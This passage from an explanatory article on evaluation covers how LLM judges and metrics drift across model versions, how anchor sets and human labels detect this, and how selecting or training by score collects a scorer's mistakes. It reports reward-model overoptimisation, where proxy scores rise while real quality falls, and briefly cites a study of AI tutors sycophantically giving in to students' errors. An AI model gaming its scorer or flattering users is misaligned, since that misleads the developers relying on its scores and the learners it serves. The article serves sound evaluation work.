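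The theorem also assumes simple random sampling. A judge that is weaker than the model overall may be stronger on some topics, and a team that samples each topic separately could gain more there. Sampling separately rarely made much difference on MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the gain was less than a factor of two in every subject. When those models judged GPT-4, the gain exceeded a factor of two in six subjects for one judge and in one subject for the other.

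The team can save much more labelling if it already knows the scorer's error rates. Shen and colleagues show that when the rates are known exactly, the variance keeps falling as the scorer grades more outputs, even if the number of human labels stays the same. With thousands of labels from earlier versions, the shop could estimate a new version's pass rate with almost no new labels. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes the error rates are unknown. The saving depends on the rates being the same for the new version, and that assumption failed for Gemma's biology answers.

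The limit applies to estimating a pass rate, so a team that only wants a ranking may need fewer labels. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that knew the right answer to only 60% of MMLU questions and chose a wrong answer at random for the rest. It ranked the models almost perfectly because its errors didn't favour any of them. To check whether a real judge's errors favour one version over another, the shop has to label some outputs from each version it compares.

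## Does a scorer stay valid when the systems it scores change?

A calibration set shows how often a scorer was wrong about certain outputs at a certain time. Those error rates can change when a new chatbot writes differently or when a supplier updates the judge model. If the shop starts to choose or train chatbots by their scores, it will also end up with more and more replies that the judge misgrades, even if the judge grades each reply as well as before.

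### Judges trained on older models' answers

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether judges trained on older models' answers can grade newer models' answers. The older group of open models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and the newer group solved 42% to 50%. All the models came out within about nine months, so the groups differ more in ability than in age. As in JudgeBench, each test item paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one in both orders of presentation. The researchers fine-tuned three small and medium-sized models with three training methods, producing nine judges for each group of answers.

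All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers to the same questions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Before any judge training, the three models they were built from already did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the stronger models' answers, perhaps because a strong model's wrong answers are more plausible. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the judges had become outdated.

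The gain from retraining is better evidence. Judges trained from scratch on the stronger models' answers graded those answers more accurately than the old judges did, by an average of 4.1 points (range 0.3 to 7.6). They lost only 1.1 points on average on the weaker models' answers, so a team could use them for both. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge more than reasoning, retraining improved accuracy by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

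Singh and colleagues also tried giving the old judges a shorter round of extra training on the new answers. The three judges gained 3.3, 0.7 and 0.0 points of accuracy, compared with 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3 when retrained from scratch with the same method. They conclude that extra training removes most of the advantage of retraining from scratch, but by their own accuracy figures, most of that advantage remained.

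In 17 of 18 cases, the trained judges were also less accurate on new answers to unseen questions than on new answers to questions from the training data, by up to 10.2 points. The difference was under 2 points for the untrained models, so most of the drop came from familiarity with the training questions. If the shop trains a judge on last year's questions and checks it on the same ones, it will overestimate how well the judge handles questions about a new range of gift cards.

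A prompted judge has no training labels that can become outdated, but its error rates can still differ between systems, as they did for Gemma and Qwen in Fiedler's experiment.

### A new version of the judge

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave old and new versions of three open judge models the same research proposals and the same prompt. They measured the change in average score, in standard deviations, and how much of the top-scoring 30% of proposals changed. Some of that top group changes even when the same version is rerun, so the last column gives only the additional change from the update.

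| Update | Change in average score | Top 30% replaced | Added by the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.5 to 3.6** | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| **Gemma 3 to 4** | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| **Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2** | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The change in a model's average score is a poor measure of how much a new version damages its scoring. Gemma's average barely changed, but the new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than the old version did. The new version of Mistral gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, so its top 30% was largely arbitrary, although it still wrote specific comments on each proposal.

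If the scores have shifted but their order hasn't changed, a team can convert the old scores to the new scale. If the order has changed, the team has to rescore the old outputs with the new judge or keep using the old one. A judge that gives almost every output the same score is useless for that task, at least with that prompt.

Zhang and Yang propose using about 200 judge calls on a small, varied set of items to find out which fault has occurred. They tested this on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On 48 proposals, the new version was 0.45 standard deviations stricter, and the two versions disagreed about whether a proposal passed 12.5% of the time. On a larger pool, the new version was 0.73 standard deviations stricter, and the versions disagreed 33% of the time. The small test identified the right fault but badly understated the size of the change. Converting the scores reduced the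 disagreement from 33% to 19%.

A newer judge isn't reliably better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates on essay scoring. Agreement with human scores clearly rose after two updates and clearly fell after two others. Claude Sonnet's agreement rose from version 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next smallest gave a robust gain.

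The shop should keep using one version of its judge if the supplier allows it. If the supplier can change the model without notice, a falling score may mean a worse chatbot or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of outputs with human labels that the current judge repeatedly rescores. The outputs and labels never change, so if the judge's verdicts on them change by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed. The method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 trial runs. When Li made the judge's prompt stricter, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

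Repeated checks need a stricter threshold than a single check. Li found that a standard test at the 5% level, rerun after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Even if the checks are weekly, 52 independent tests at that level would give at least one false alarm in 93% of years. A level of 0.1% would reduce this to about 5%.

An anchor set contains replies from old chatbots, so it can't show whether the judge scores a new one accurately. If the chatbot's score rises while the judge's scores on the anchor set stay the same, the chatbot may have improved, or it may have started to write in a way that the judge overrates. Telling which happened requires human labels on the new replies.

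### Selecting by score collects the scorer's mistakes

Suppose a scorer passes 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, and a model writes 10,000 answers to fairly hard questions. If 20% are good, the scorer passes 1,900 good answers and 400 bad ones, so 83% of those it passes are good. On much harder questions, only 1% might be good. The scorer then passes 95 good answers and 495 bad ones, so only 16% of those it passes are good. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but the second set has fewer good answers to pass and more bad ones to pass by mistake.

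A team that keeps only passing answers, to show to users or to train the next model, will therefore collect mostly mistakes on its hardest tasks. For 83% of the kept answers to be correct again, the scorer would have to pass 0.2% of bad answers instead of 5%.

Repeated attempts inflate the score further. On the hardest questions, a single answer passes 5.9% of the time and is good 1% of the time. If the model writes up to 16 independent answers and submits the first that passes, it gets a pass on 62% of these questions, but the submitted answer is good on only 10% of all of them. The system has improved by 9 percentage points, while its score has risen by 56.

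*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how much less valid a scorer can become when a language model is optimised against it. The scorers were *reward models*, which are trained to predict which of two answers people prefer and whose scores developers use to train language models. Because human labels were too expensive for the experiment, a large "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. The researchers used most of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by taking the highest-scoring of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to score higher.

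The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For the highest-scoring of *n* answers, the gold score followed

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far selection had moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces the *d* inside the brackets. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to better gold scores.

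Simple random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, each extra point of proxy score still brings half a point of real quality on average. The proxy must therefore also have errors of another kind. The experiment used models from the GPT-3 generation and included no human judgements of the optimised answers, so it is better evidence of the general pattern than of how large the problem is today.

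In August 2025, the organisers of a yearly translation competition published an automatic ranking of the entries (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). They warned that it might favour systems that write several translations and use a metric to choose among them. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair. When professional annotators rated the translations, it placed considerably below the top systems (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The metrics had overrated it, although it was still the best entry in the competition's category for restricted systems.

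These rankings can't show how much of the gap came from selection, because the systems differed in many ways. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of selection by keeping the translation model the same. For English to Chinese, they had the model write 20 candidates for each text and used COMET to choose one. The COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, a gain that would normally mean people preferred the new translations more than 90% of the time. But chrF, which measures character overlap with a reference translation, fell from 43.2 to 39.8. On other translations that did have human ratings, COMET also overstated the quality of those it had helped choose.

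Choosing outputs with BLEURT, another trained metric, also inflated COMET's scores, though by less. The two metrics were trained on similar data and share some errors. A team that selects outputs with one scorer and reports the score from a similar one therefore has no independent check.

Automated scores may also diverge from human judgement over several generations of models. METR found that pass rates on SWE-bench Verified rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the rate at which maintainers would accept the code, but calls this weak evidence. When it counted only models that led the benchmark at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

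### When to collect new labels

The shop can tie new human labels to events that could change the scorer's errors. These quantities suit a small product:

| What happens | What to check |
|---|---|
| **A new chatbot model, or a clear change in length or style** | People label 100 random passes and 100 random fails from the new version |
| **A new judge model or judge prompt** | Both versions rescore the anchor set, and people label new replies if the verdicts differ by more than they do on a rerun |
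| **Selection or training by score** | People label 100 random passes from the selected replies |
| **A score that moves by more than its margin of error** | People label replies whose verdict changed, and a random sample of the rest |
| **A new returns policy or rubric** | People relabel the anchor replies that it affects |
| **Three months without any of these** | People label 50 random replies, in case customers' questions have changed |

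The quickest way to find the problem with hard tasks is to have people label outputs that the scorer passed. If only 16% of those outputs are good, 100 labels will give an estimate between about 9% and 23%, which is more than enough evidence to stop a release. The quarterly sample of 50 labels will reveal only a large change.

To tell a real gain from a scorer error, developers need human labels on outputs from both versions. Suppose the old and new chatbots answer the same 200 questions, none of which the developer used for tuning. The judge changes its verdict from fail to pass on 22 questions and from pass to fail on 6, so the pass rate rises by 8 percentage points. Reviewers then label both replies to those 28 questions without knowing which version wrote them or what the judge decided. They find 12 improvements and 5 declines, a net gain of 7 questions, or 3.5 points.

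The other 172 questions also need checking, since the judge may have passed both replies when the new one is wrong. Reviewers label both replies to a random 40 of these questions and find that the new reply is worse on 2 and better on none. At that rate, the new reply would be worse on about 9 of the 172, a loss of 4.3 points. The estimated overall change is a loss of 0.8 points, give or take about 5, so at most about half of the 8-point gain was real. The check takes 136 labels, compared with 400 for labelling everything.

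Human reviewers can change too. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a working system that checks both its reviewers and its judge against a separate audit. Whether the reviewers or the judge were more accurate depended on the criterion and changed over time. Both improved, but the company revised its guidelines, trained its reviewers and updated its judge during the same period, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

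### Does rechecking use up the savings?

Rechecking a scorer against human labels reduces the saving, by an amount that depends on how often something important changes. Suppose the shop scores 500 replies a week for 50 weeks, at the same invented prices as before. Human labels for all of them would cost $50,000 a year, and the scorer costs $250. Six rechecks a year, each using 200 human labels, add $2,400, which leaves most of the saving.

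The objection is much stronger if the shop replaces its chatbot model every week. Rechecking the scorer every week would cost $20,000 a year, and if the pass rate is near 85%, human labels on 200 randomly chosen outputs would estimate it to within 5 points without any scorer.

One safeguard is to run two different scorers and have people label mainly the outputs on which the scorers disagree. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors that give in to students' mistakes, did this with two judge models. The researchers labelled all 530 disagreements and found that the tutor had given in to the student in 520 of them. They also labelled 100 random cases on which the judges agreed, and in 10 of these they overturned the judges' verdict that the tutor had not given in. At that rate, 5,000 agreed cases would contain about 500 errors, almost as many as the number of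 disagreements.

Kohli's nine judges were wrong about as often when they were unanimous as when they disagreed, so a team that labels only disagreements will miss many shared mistakes. To estimate the overall pass rate, the team also has to label some cases where the judges agree and treat the two groups as a stratified sample.

Whether labeling mainly the replies on which two scorers disagree saves labels depends on how often the scorers are wrong together. Suppose they disagree on 80 of 1,000 replies, and people label all 80 and a random 60 of the other 920. If people overturn 3% of the agreed verdicts, the margin of error on the pass rate is about 4 points, compared with 6 for 140 replies drawn at random. If they overturn 10%, the margin is about 7 points, which is worse than random sampling.
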